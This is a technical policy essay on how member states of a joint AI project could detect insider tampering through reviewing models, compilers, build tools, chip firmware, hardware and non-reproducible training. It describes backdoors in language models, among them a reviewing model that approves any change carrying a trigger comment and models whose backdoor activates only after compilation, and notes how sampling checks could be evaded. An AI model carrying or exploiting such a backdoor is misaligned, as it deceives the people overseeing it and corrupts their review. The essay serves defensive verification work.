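The members also have to ask who built the reviewing model. If it came from a company in state C, they would be relying on C in every review, much as if C had supplied all the human reviewers. A backdoor in that model could make it approve any change that contained a certain comment. Using an earlier version of the joint model as the reviewer would be no better, because an insider who had tampered with that version could use it to approve tampering with its successor.

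Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check one another's work. A joint project could do the same with models from different countries and have a person read every change the models disagree on. Models trained on much the same web text may still miss the same problems, so the project should periodically plant harmless flaws in the code and count how many each human or model reviewer catches.

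### Delay, vetoes and national blocs

Shared approval slows work. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their proposed security measures cause enough delay to discourage companies from adopting them. The delay from shared approval depends heavily on how many approvals are required. The table assumes a project with seven members, each with a 90 per cent chance of answering within a day, independently of the others.

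| Approvals needed | States needed to block a change | Chance of enough answers within a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 5 | over 99.9% |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 99.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 97.4% |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 85.0% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 47.8% |

Requiring unanimous approval would delay about half of all changes by more than a day, even if nobody objected. It would also let any member state stall the training run until it got something it wanted, such as more computing time. With a low approval threshold, a few states could push through a change that the rest opposed.

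Voting blocs make it harder to choose a threshold. Suppose three of the seven states always vote together. They can approve anything by themselves if three approvals are enough, and block anything if five or more are required. Only a threshold of four prevents both. No threshold prevents both for a bloc of four, so the other three states would have to rely on their own tests of the model.

The project can avoid some of the delay by letting training continue while the signers decide. If they reject a checkpoint a day later, the team goes back to the last approved one and loses a day's computing, or less than 2 per cent of a 60-day run. This works for checkpoints and settings, but the model's release should wait for every required signature, because outsiders may have copied the model by the time the signers object.

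The approval process also needs a rule for requests that go unanswered. If they count as approved after a day, an insider can get a malicious change through by submitting it on a public holiday. If they count as refused, a state can veto a change without giving a reason. A reasonable compromise is to treat silence as refusal but pass the request to a deputy from the same state after a few hours, and to require a written reason for any explicit refusal.

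Requiring several people to approve an action helps a lot when the action is rare and easy to define, such as replacing a checkpoint or releasing a model. A handful of signatures then stops a lone insider with little extra work. For everyday code and data, the benefit depends on whether reviewers would recognise a harmful change, and the experiments on code review suggest that they often wouldn't. Requiring five signatures on every small edit would probably make reviews worse, because busy people would start signing without reading.

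## Tampering through compilers and build tools

When two engineers approve a change to the data filter, they read its source code, the text that programmers write. The machines run an executable, a file of numeric instructions that another program, the compiler, produces from the source code. An insider who can tamper with the compiler can therefore change what the machines do without changing the source code that reviewers read.

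### Thompson's rigged compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained this attack in three stages in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

Ken Thompson began with a program that produces an exact copy of its own source code. Programmers write these for fun, but such a program can also carry any amount of extra material and copy that too.

The second stage shows how a compiler can preserve something that is no longer in its source. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. Thompson's example is a new symbol, \v, which stands for character number 11. The existing compiler rejects any source that uses \v, so the programmer first writes 11 into the compiler's source as the value of \v, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with \v, because the installed compiler already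 translates \v as 11, and every later version will do the same.

In the third stage, Thompson used this for an attack. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result accepted either the user's password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed, so he added a second change that inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, he could restore the clean source, and the installed compiler would still produce rigged login programs and rigged compilers.

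An insider who had tampered with the project's compiler might target the program that checks the signatures on checkpoints. Every member could read that program's source and compile it on its own machines with the project's compiler, and all of them would get the same rigged program.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Nobody could build a frontier model under that rule, so the practical question is how far several parties who distrust each other can check a compiler.

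### Compiling twice with a second compiler

Henry Spencer suggested a test in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler (2009) worked out the details in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proved that the test works under stated assumptions, and tried it on real compilers.

Suppose a project uses compiler A and has A's source code. It also has T, a compiler from an unrelated developer. Both translate the same source correctly, but into different instructions. For example, A translates every addition as instruction 17, and T translates it as instruction 42.

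| Step | Compiler | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | A's source | A1, a file that contains 42s |
| 2 | A1 | A's source | A2, a file that contains 17s |
| 3 | none | none | The testers compare A2 with the original A, bit for bit |

A1 contains 42s because T produced it, but it follows A's source, so it writes 17s whenever it compiles something. A2 therefore contains 17s. An honest A does too, since an earlier copy of A compiled it from the same source, so the two files should be identical. If A is rigged, its file also contains the instructions that recognise the login program and the compiler. T had no such instructions to pass on, so A2 lacks them and the files differ.

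For the test to work, the testers need good grounds for believing that T contains no hidden change that affects this job, though T can be slow. T must also support every language feature that A's source uses. A must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The testers also have to trust the machines, the program that compares the files, and the way they obtained A and its source.

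If the files match and the assumptions hold, A does what its source code specifies. Someone still has to read that source, because a backdoor written openly in it would pass the test. A mismatch means only that at least one assumption was wrong. When Wheeler tried the method on a small C compiler, for instance, it revealed an ordinary bug. It also exposed a small compiler that someone had deliberately rigged. The method worked on GCC, a large, widely used compiler, but only after many failed attempts.

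An insider would have to rig both T and A to defeat the comparison, whereas rigging T would be enough if testers took the seemingly simpler route of compiling everything with T alone. Wheeler adds that testers can repeat the test with several compilers, or use one that they keep secret so that an attacker can't prepare for it.

This suits a joint project well, since each member could choose its own T and wouldn't have to trust anyone else's. But a state that reported a mismatch would have to show its compiler to the others, because they would otherwise suspect that T had caused the mismatch.

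### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds offer a simpler check for programs other than compilers. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can produce an identical executable, bit for bit. If five states each build the data filter at home and their hashes all match the official copy's, nobody added anything to that copy during or after the build.

Ordinary software often fails this test for innocent reasons. Most commonly, the build writes the current date and time into the file. It may also record the name of the folder in which it ran.

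Volunteers who develop Debian, a free operating system, have worked on this for more than a decade and fixed 4,347 bugs that prevented it. In the talk *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026), one of the volunteers, reports the results of rebuilding the packages that Debian actually distributes. A package is one program or library with its supporting files.

| Part of Debian, May 2026 | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
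|---|---|---|
| Next release, standard PC processors | 97.2% | 512 |
| Next release, RISC-V processors | 91.6% | 338 |
| Current release, standard PC processors | 95.6% | 803 |
| Security updates to the current release, standard PC processors | 82.7% | 15 |

That month Debian made reproducibility a requirement. According to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026), its software now keeps out of the next release any new package that nobody can reproduce and any existing package that stops being reproducible. Debian said in a follow-up message that it allows exceptions on request, and older packages that were already failing can stay for now.

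Levsen shows a computer on which 97 per cent of the 2,268 installed packages were reproducible and 60 were not. An insider would choose one of those 60, because a difference between two builds of it wouldn't surprise anyone. A joint project would do better to install far fewer packages and insist on reproducing all of them.

Levsen also urges others to run their own rebuilding services and asks the audience whether they want to put "all your trust in me". For a joint project, the equivalent is a rebuilding service in each member state.

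Reproducible builds don't defeat Thompson's attack, because everyone who uses the same rigged compiler gets the same rigged executable. The project would have to test the compiler separately or build it up from almost nothing. The second approach begins with a program so small that a person can check every byte. That program builds a slightly more capable one, which builds the next, until the chain reaches a full compiler. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, another free operating system, announced a chain that starts from a program of 357 bytes. The chain still has to run on a computer with ready-made software, so users must take some software on trust, though much less than before.

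### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The British government spent years trying to match source code from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to the programs the company shipped. Many British networks contained Huawei equipment. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists examined its products for weaknesses.

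Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services. GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers. The head of its cyber-security arm, the NCSC, chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre, and they found no major problem.

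The centre had Huawei's source code on site, but headquarters had at first sent only part of the code for each product. Headquarters delivered everything again in 2017, and the centre found that all the new packages contained more code than the old ones.

The specialists also needed to show that this code produced the programs running in British networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes how Huawei's engineers failed to get the same result each time they built a product. The centre and Huawei got one of four trial products to build repeatably. Without a link between the code the specialists had read and the equipment in use, the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had the risks under control. The board was also worried that another supplier's software inside Huawei's products would lose its regular support in 2020.

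A year later, no British operator had been able to install the one repeatable product, because it depended on versions of other software that didn't fit their networks. The centre hadn't finished checking the other three. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) attributes these problems to the way Huawei built its software. Build machines still contained leftovers from earlier jobs. Many tools were long out of date, and some produced different output from the same input. The centre could not easily recreate many of the build environments. Components with identical version numbers differed significantly.

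One version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of the OpenSSL encryption library, in four versions, and 304 partial copies. A later version had only six complete copies, but apparently still included code with ten publicly known security holes, some dating from 2006. The centre and the NCSC decided that redesigning the whole build process made more sense than continuing to match programs one at a time.

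The NCSC did not believe that interference by the Chinese state had caused these defects. But the centre couldn't show that the code it had read was the code in the networks, so even a perfect review of that code couldn't have ruled out backdoors. Huawei (2019) was therefore wrong to claim that the 2019 report confirmed that its equipment had none. The disorder would also have helped an insider hide a tampered build, since it would have been one more unexplained difference among many.

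Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. In 2020, the UK's HCSEC Oversight Board again gave limited assurance (Digital Watch, *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*). The board then reported progress on matching source code to compiled programs, but no overall improvement in software quality during 2020 (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021).

British officials first demanded proper control of code and build tools in 2010, when Huawei's equipment was already in the networks. A joint project has more leverage before it signs a contract, and could then refuse any software its members can't rebuild.

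### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In July 2020 the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove it all from their networks by the end of 2027. The government did not claim to have found a backdoor, and the build problems weren't the deciding factor. Ministers already knew about those problems in January, when they allowed Huawei to supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of the 5G networks.

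American policy changed in May, when the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its products around other components, and said it could no longer be confident of managing the security risks of future equipment. Growing pressure from Washington and from the governing party's members of parliament probably also played a part.

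### The patient contributor to XZ Utils

XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in most versions of Linux, had public code, whereas Huawei's was secret and badly organised. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. Other accounts, possibly run by the same people, complained that the only maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer with the power to publish releases. The name is probably an alias for one or more unknown people, according to *How the XZ backdoor works* (Alden, 2024).

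Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor. It targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, and would have let an attacker run any program on an affected server. Most of the hostile code was in files that looked like test data. A script that unpacked it during the build was in the release archives but not in the public repository, where other developers review changes. According to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, Jia Tan's account had created and signed the archives, so anyone who checked the signature would have found it genuine.

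Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer, found the backdoor by accident while measuring his system's speed. He noticed that failed logins used a lot of processor time and took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the code had reached the test versions of some Linux systems and one version in everyday use, but according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Freund had probably caught it before anybody could exploit it.

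Reproducible builds would not have exposed the XZ Utils backdoor, because anyone who rebuilt the program from the release archive would have got the same backdoored result. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed an extra build script. A joint project should therefore build only from the repository its reviewers see, and the reviewers should ask where every test file came from. The project also can't rely on luck. Andres Freund found the backdoor after noticing that SSH logins had slowed down, and a slightly faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed.

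Jia Tan needed more than two years to gain this position, but an engineer sent by a member state to a joint project might get similar access in the first week.

### Compilers that change a model

AI projects also use a different type of compiler. A machine-learning compiler takes a model's weights and its list of calculations and produces a program that runs quickly on a particular chip. To save time it may merge steps or add numbers in a different order. The order matters slightly because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

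(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010

Real chips keep more digits, which makes the differences much smaller but still large enough to change the answer when two options are almost tied. If a model scores "approve" at 2.0003 and "refuse" at 2.0001, a change of 0.0003 in one score can reverse the decision.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) reports that an attacker can design a model so that compiling it activates a hidden backdoor, even when the compiler is official and unmodified. The researchers made models that behaved normally before compilation, even when the input contained the backdoor's trigger. After compilation, the trigger worked. On ordinary inputs the two versions agreed 100 per cent of the time, so a developer who compared them in the usual way would not have noticed the backdoor.

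In that attack, the insider prepares the weights and a compiler that has not been tampered with completes the backdoor. *ImpNet* (2022) had earlier described backdoors inserted during compilation, which are absent from both the training data and the original weights. In either case, the members could verify the hash of the approved checkpoint and still serve users a compromised model.

The obvious defence is to test the compiled model, since that is the one people will use. Microsoft's trigger scanner and Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison method, both published in 2026, might help, but only if testers can apply them to the compiled version. That could be difficult because both rely on the model's internal calculations, and a compiler may merge the steps that testers want to see.

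The project could also keep checking after release by running a random 1 per cent of users' prompts through an uncompiled copy of the model and comparing the scores for each token. It should compare scores rather than wording, which can differ by chance even without tampering. If the trigger were used 300 times, the chance of sampling at least one use would be about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but an insider who needed the backdoor only once would probably escape detection.

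It is less clear how much an attacker could achieve this way with a large language model. Changing one token might turn a refusal into an answer, but steering a long reply towards a particular goal would probably be harder.

### What the members would have to rebuild

The software that trains a model has many layers, and tampering with any of them could affect the result. The table leaves out the firmware built into the chips, which lies beneath the other layers.

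| Layer | What an insider could do there | How members could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and chip drivers | Alter any file or program on the machine | Rebuild from source where the supplier publishes it |
| General compiler, such as GCC | Rig every program that it builds | Compile it twice with an independent compiler |
| Python, the usual programming language for AI, and its add-on packages | Change data as it loads | Use few packages and rebuild them all |
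| The chip maker's compiler and mathematics libraries | Make certain calculations slightly wrong | Rebuild, or inspect the source at a supervised site |
| Software that passes numbers between chips | Alter updates to the weights on the way | Rebuild and compare |
| Machine-learning framework, such as PyTorch, and its compiler | Distort training or add a backdoor to the finished model | Rebuild, and test the compiled model |
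| The project's own filters, training code and checkpoint loader | Let in poisoned data or an unapproved model | Review by two states, then rebuild |
| Software that answers users | Change the standing instructions or the replies | Rebuild, and give every member access to the servers |

The chip maker's software may be the most difficult layer. Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, keeps the source code for important parts of its software secret. AMD, a partner in EFAI, publishes most of its equivalent. If a supplier won't publish its code, the members could ask for a centre like the one in Banbury, but they should make sure the centre can build the programs as well as read the source.

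All these layers also change often. The project could freeze one version of each before a training run and have every member rebuild the whole set and compare hashes. Later security patches would go through the same process, which might delay an urgent patch by a day or more.

If six members get the same hash and the seventh doesn't, the engineers know which program to examine, but the cause may just be a wrong setting. If all seven hashes match, the engineers know which programs the project approved for training. They would still need other evidence that only those programs produced the weights, which they could get, for example, by repeating some of the training.

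With limited staff, the members should probably start by checking the programs that verify signatures and load checkpoints. These can be short and need few other packages, so several states could realistically read every line and build them with their own compilers. A machine-learning framework has millions of lines of code, so the members would have to settle for checking that their builds match and reviewing the most sensitive parts.

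## Tampering through chips and firmware

The programs that the members rebuild and compare all run on hardware that someone else made. Firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and controls its basic functions, sits between the programs and the hardware. If a supplier or an insider has altered the hardware or firmware, approved programs may not do what their source code specifies.

### The parts of an AI machine

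Accelerators are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, but a data centre has other chips too. Nvidia says each rack of its Vera Rubin system, now in full production, has 72 accelerators and 36 main processors, along with network cards, switches, and processors that manage storage and security.

| Part | Normal job | What someone who controlled it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Calculates predictions and updates to the weights | Return wrong results |
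| Main processor | Runs the training program and loads the data | Change the program, data or weights |
| Network card | Moves data between machines | Copy, delay or alter unencrypted data |
| Switch between accelerators | Passes on updates and, in Vera Rubin, adds some of them up | Return a wrong total |
| Management controller | Lets staff restart, configure and update a machine remotely | Install altered firmware or shut the machine down |

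No one is publicly known to have tampered with the training of a large model in any of these ways, but security researchers take the possibility seriously. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of Nvidia's H100 accelerator, assumes that an attacker may change the chip's settings through the management controller or try to replace its firmware.

### Why it is easier to spoil a run than to steer it

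Suppose 1,000 accelerators each calculate the slope for one weight, and the training program averages the results. If the correct average is 0.5 but one rigged accelerator returns a million, the average rises to about 1,000, and the program changes the weight by about 2,000 times the correct amount. The loss would probably jump, and the engineers would go back to an earlier checkpoint. Many programs limit the size of an update to prevent this, but smaller errors could still waste weeks of computing.

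Copying a model doesn't require much understanding of it either. Nvidia lists its newest network card at 800 gigabits a second per port, so one port could in theory send a one-terabyte model in ten seconds. Sending it out of the building would take longer, because the outside connection is probably slower and more closely watched.

To plant a backdoor, a rigged accelerator would have to return the updates that training on poisoned documents would have produced. It would need the documents, and it would have to do the extra calculations without delaying the other accelerators. It would also have to work out which of the numbers passing through it belonged to which weights. The arrangement of those numbers changes when engineers change the training software, so someone who designed the chip years earlier could hardly have prepared for it. Altered firmware is more flexible because the attacker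 can update it.

It would be simpler to alter documents as the machine loads them, which amounts to data poisoning. The project can guard against this by rechecking the hashes once the data reach the main processor, but that is useless if the processor is compromised.

### How a chip proves what it is running

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about which software it is running. On the H100, according to Gu and colleagues, it works roughly like this:

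1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip. It also issues a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine.
2. When the chip starts, code that nobody can change runs first. The chip checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware and takes a hash of it, called a measurement. It combines the secret key with the measurements to make another key, which will sign the report.
3. A program called the verifier checks the chain of certificates that leads back to Nvidia, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has withdrawn any of them.
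4. The chip sends the verifier a signed report with 64 records of measurements.
5. The verifier compares these with the values that Nvidia has published for that version of the firmware.

Suppose the correct measurement is 5c19, and an insider installs altered firmware with the measurement e07b. The verifier finds that e07b isn't on Nvidia's list and rejects the chip. The altered firmware can't simply report 5c19, because the chip measures it before it runs.

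The main processor produces a similar report about the software the machine loaded at startup. The members can rebuild their own software and calculate the correct value themselves, so they don't need to get it from the manufacturer.

If everything matches, the members know that a genuine chip loaded approved firmware, but not whether that firmware has flaws or whether the training data were clean. They could keep the signed reports as part of the evidence of how the project trained the model.

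### Confidential computing and its cost

Attestation is usually part of confidential computing, the use of secure enclaves to protect data from a machine's operator. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that Nvidia's H100 left its own memory and the links between accelerators unprotected. The next generation added encryption for both. Vera Rubin extends the protection to a whole rack, and the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) lists an Nvidia talk about extending it across several machines.

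In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance overhead of this protection by running the same work with it on and off, using one machine with eight accelerators.

| Work | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| Training a model with 41 billion weights, using 16-bit numbers | 13% more time |
| Training the same model, using mostly 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |
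| Training a model with about 43 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token | 11% more time |
| Answering users, with well-configured software | about 1 to 3% less output |
| Answering users, with unadjusted software | 30 to 40% less output |

A 13 per cent slowdown would add about eight days to a 60-day training run. But a frontier run needs thousands of accelerators in many machines, and the protection blocks direct transfers between a network card and an accelerator, so the data have to go through the main processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds or test whether the protection is secure. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in the technology.

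Confidential computing also disables some tools engineers use to time an accelerator's calculations, because those tools could leak protected data. That would make it harder to notice a rigged chip doing extra work.

### Attacks that researchers have demonstrated

Gu and colleagues found a weakness in a real H100 system, which encrypted the contents of commands to the accelerator but left information about the queue exposed. Someone who controlled the machine might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported this to Nvidia but did not show that anyone could use it to change what a model learns.

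In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published a more serious attack, TEE.fail. They placed a device between a machine's main processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from the traffic. According to SecurityWeek, the keys can include attestation keys that an attacker could use to undermine Nvidia's protection as well, and run AI work without that protection.

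The attack requires physical access to the machine. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because its technology was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position.

That limit may be acceptable to a company renting machines from a large cloud provider, but it is a much bigger problem for a joint project, because the state hosting the data centre has physical access and may be the one the others suspect. Attestation can still help against an engineer working remotely. To protect the machines from their host, the members would also need seals, cameras and guards from several states. Even if all these protections worked, the host could still switch the machines off.

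### Why the chip maker's home state matters

Nvidia signs the firmware, issues the certificates and publishes the measurements that a verifier should accept. If the American government secretly persuaded the company to approve altered firmware, that firmware would pass every member's check. Juniper's customers had the same problem when the false constant was in the official release.

There is no public evidence that Nvidia has done this. But Gu and colleagues found that most of the relevant parts of its system were closed to outsiders, so buyers can't check by reading the code. Chinese officials have questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20 chip.

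None of the seven EFAI countries is home to a leading maker of AI accelerators, and AMD, the project's partner, is also American. Using both companies' chips would help if only one company were compromised, but less if the American government had influenced both. In Forethought's proposed project, the United States would hold most of the votes and be home to the main chip makers, so attestation would give the other eight founders little protection against it.

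A chip maker could also stop a run by withdrawing certificates, if the project's machines were set to refuse chips without valid ones. Nvidia lets operators do the checks without an outside connection, which should reduce this risk, but the reference measurements still come from Nvidia.

The members could freeze one version of the firmware before training and accept only its measurements, even if Nvidia later approved others. This would block a special version made halfway through the run, but not a backdoor already in the frozen version. To look for such a backdoor, the members would need the source code and a way to rebuild the firmware from it, both of which Britain wanted from Huawei.

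### Comparing a chip with its design

A backdoor may also be in the circuits themselves. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes a 2023 study in which researchers looked for altered circuits by photographing chips with an electron microscope, taking 4,225 images of one chip. This destroyed the chips, because the researchers first had to strip them down with chemicals and machine tools.

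The team already had the finished chips, so they made small changes to the design files rather than the chips, then looked for places where the two no longer matched. They found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres across. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits used to build chips. At that rate, about one in 3,000, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms.

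In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images with a better method of comparison and found all 40 changes. They also found a more basic problem, which is that some cells that do opposite things look the same in the images. For instance, one cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and another outputs 1 when they are the same. The researchers used such pairs to design a backdoor that would give a program on a small processor powers it shouldn't have. One person with access to the design files at the factory might be able to swap one cell for its lookalike.

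Designers can avoid these pairs, and Dorschel and colleagues expect that doing so would have very little effect on a chip's size or speed. A joint project that buys finished accelerators doesn't have that choice. To check the chips, it would also need the design files, which the manufacturer may refuse to hand over. Without them, the members can only compare one chip with another, which won't reveal a backdoor that is in all of them. Even with the files, the comparison won't reveal a backdoor that the designer put in the design itself.

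X-rays can examine a chip without destroying it, but Dorschel and colleagues say that existing methods either show too little detail or require a particle accelerator. Electron microscopy needs expensive equipment and many hours of skilled work. With either technique, the members could inspect only a sample of the chips.

### One rigged board among 50

Suppose a project receives 50 circuit boards and destroys five, chosen at random, to inspect them. If one board is rigged, the chance that it is among the five is:

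5 ÷ 50 = 0.10, or 10 per cent

If ten boards are rigged, the inspectors miss them all only if every board they pick is one of the 40 good ones:

1 − (40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46) ≈ 0.69, or 69 per cent

Even if inspectors always recognised a rigged board when they opened it, they would have to destroy 48 of the 50 boards to have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a single rigged one.

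If 1 per cent of 16,000 accelerators are rigged, destroying 300 to inspect them gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one is rigged, the chance is less than 2 per cent. An attacker therefore has good reason to rig as few as possible. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) notes that a dishonest factory could alter a small part of a batch of bank cards, so a few clean samples wouldn't show that the rest were clean.

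One rigged board might be enough to spoil a run or copy part of the model. An attack that needed many boards would be much riskier for the attacker. The other members should wait until after delivery to choose which boards to open, so that neither the supplier nor the host can predict the choice.

### The UK–Norway work on nuclear warheads

Britain and Norway faced a similar problem when they studied how inspectors might verify that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead. The inspectors need to know that a sealed container holds what the host has declared. A radiation detector could help them, but the full measurement might reveal how to build the weapon.

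In 2007 the two countries began to develop a simple, fairly cheap device called an information barrier, according to Mykkeltveit (2012). It takes the measurement and shows the inspectors only whether the object passes. The host has to be sure that the device doesn't leak secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure that it doesn't pass every object. A host that builds the device and controls the site can design "a machine that always gives you a green light", Princeton's Alexander Glaser told Princeton Engineering (2019).

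The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* says both sides must fully trust the device. Britain and Norway therefore designed it together, using radioactive cobalt-60 instead of weapons material so that they could discuss every detail freely. They also practised inspections between two invented states. According to slides published by JAEA (2016), Japan's atomic energy agency, Norway first played Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Britain played Luvania, which inspected them. In 2010 they swapped roles. Swapping roles would also suit a joint AI project, because its engineers would have to both check other states' work and accept checks on their own.

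A jointly designed device may not match its design, because one side may have altered it in storage. Building duplicates and choosing among them at random can help with this. Suppose the two sides build ten identical devices and the host stores them. On the day of the measurement, the inspectors pick one at random to use and take five others home to dismantle. The host can examine the remaining four.

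If the host has rigged one device, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors will use it. If it has rigged five, there is a 0.4 per cent chance that they will use a rigged one and take home only good ones. The host's best plan is therefore to rig one device, which has a 90 per cent chance of failure.

### The case for a processor from the 1970s

Someone may also have rigged a component before either side bought it. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost 30 years of work had not produced a widely accepted device for such measurements, partly because it is so hard to show that complex electronics contain no hidden switches. The paper proposes using the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers.

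The 6502 has only about 3,500 transistors, and they are large enough to make it much easier to check than a modern chip. Its designers also had no reason to rig it for warhead inspections decades later. The two sides would still have to check that each chip was a genuine old one and not a modern imitation.

### What would work in a data centre

Random choice works less well in a data centre than in a warhead inspection. Warhead inspectors use one device out of ten, so a single rigged device will probably go unused. A single rigged board in a data centre will probably end up in use, because the data centre uses every board that inspectors haven't destroyed.

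The members could buy standard boards from several dealers' stocks and decide at random where each one goes. To rig the project's boards, someone would then have to rig many other customers' boards too, or tamper with the right ones after delivery. The members can also attest the firmware on every board, since doing so doesn't destroy the board.

The member states can't realistically design a modern accelerator together for one project, and a simple processor like the 6502 could never train a large model. But it could do a small, important job, such as counting the states' signatures before a machine loads a checkpoint. It would be far too slow to calculate the checkpoint's hash, since a terabyte would take more than 30 years at 1,000 bytes a second. Each member could instead calculate the hash on a fast machine of its own choosing, and the simple processor would only have to compare the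 results.

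## Retraining the model to check how it was made

The members can use matching hashes and attestation reports to learn which programs the machines loaded. To check that those programs and the declared data produced the finished weights, they can rerun some or all of the training and compare the results. Even without tampering, a rerun with ordinary software almost never produces the same model.

### Why two identical runs give different weights

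The main reason is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition, as in compiled models. In training, it can wipe out a small slope altogether. With three significant digits, adding the slopes 10,000, −10,000 and 1 gives either 1 or 0:

(10,000 − 10,000) + 1 = 1

10,000 + (−10,000 + 1) = 0, because −9,999 rounds to −10,000

The differences are usually tiny, but every training step involves a huge number of these sums. An accelerator divides each long sum among many small processing units, and different chips divide it differently. In some programs, the order of addition also depends on which unit finishes first.

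Spreading the work over more chips also changes the order of the calculations. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 8 billion weights on four accelerators instead of two, and some of its predictions changed before training had begun. With 4-bit numbers, which make training cheaper, 18 times as many predictions changed as with 16-bit numbers.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes. Some chips calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's normally keep them. Different makes of chip generate different random numbers from the same seed. Ordinary data-loading programs change the order of the documents when the number of machines changes.

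The differences build up because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured this on a small image classifier, using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. A rerun of a single step differed from the original by about 0.1 per cent of the distance between two independently trained models, and a rerun of the whole training differed by about 96 per cent of that distance. A software setting meant to make results repeatable reduced the full-run difference to 57 per cent, but it slowed training and made the classifier less accurate, and it didn't help with a larger classifier.

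With ordinary software, then, the members couldn't treat different weights as evidence of tampering.

### Making training repeat exactly

Engineers can remove these differences if they plan for it before training starts. The method that adds the least computing time is to make a run repeatable on one type of chip in one arrangement. According to Rhyner and colleagues, the training software Megatron Core takes about 2 per cent longer when it does this. But whoever checks the run needs the same chips in the same arrangement, and the state that hosted the original run may be the only member that has them.

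Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a library called RepOps that gives the same result on different chips. Most of the work in training is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the resulting table is a separate sum. RepOps lets a chip calculate the entries in any order but makes it add the terms of each sum in a fixed order. With RepOps, training a model with 1 billion weights took 67 per cent longer on one Nvidia accelerator and 374 per cent longer on a less powerful one. The largest model they tried had 8 billion weights, and they only fine-tuned it, which took 126 per cent longer. Each test used a single accelerator.

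In September 2026 Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, released a complete model trained this way. The model, Open-1B, has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 accelerators for about 28 days. The software calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every machine gets the same numbers. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so anyone can repeat a step on a single computer and compare the resulting hash with the published one.

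A typical step took 28 seconds on the 48 accelerators, so a single accelerator would need about 22 minutes to repeat one step and more than three and a half years to repeat all 80,957. Gensyn therefore hopes many volunteers will each check a few steps.

Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with ordinary software. Partly for this reason, Open-1B trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and did worse on most tests. These are Gensyn's own figures, and Rhyner and colleagues point out that the company has not reported a replay on a different number of devices. An outside checker would depend on such a replay. RepOps is proprietary, so a joint project should insist on reading its source code and building it independently.

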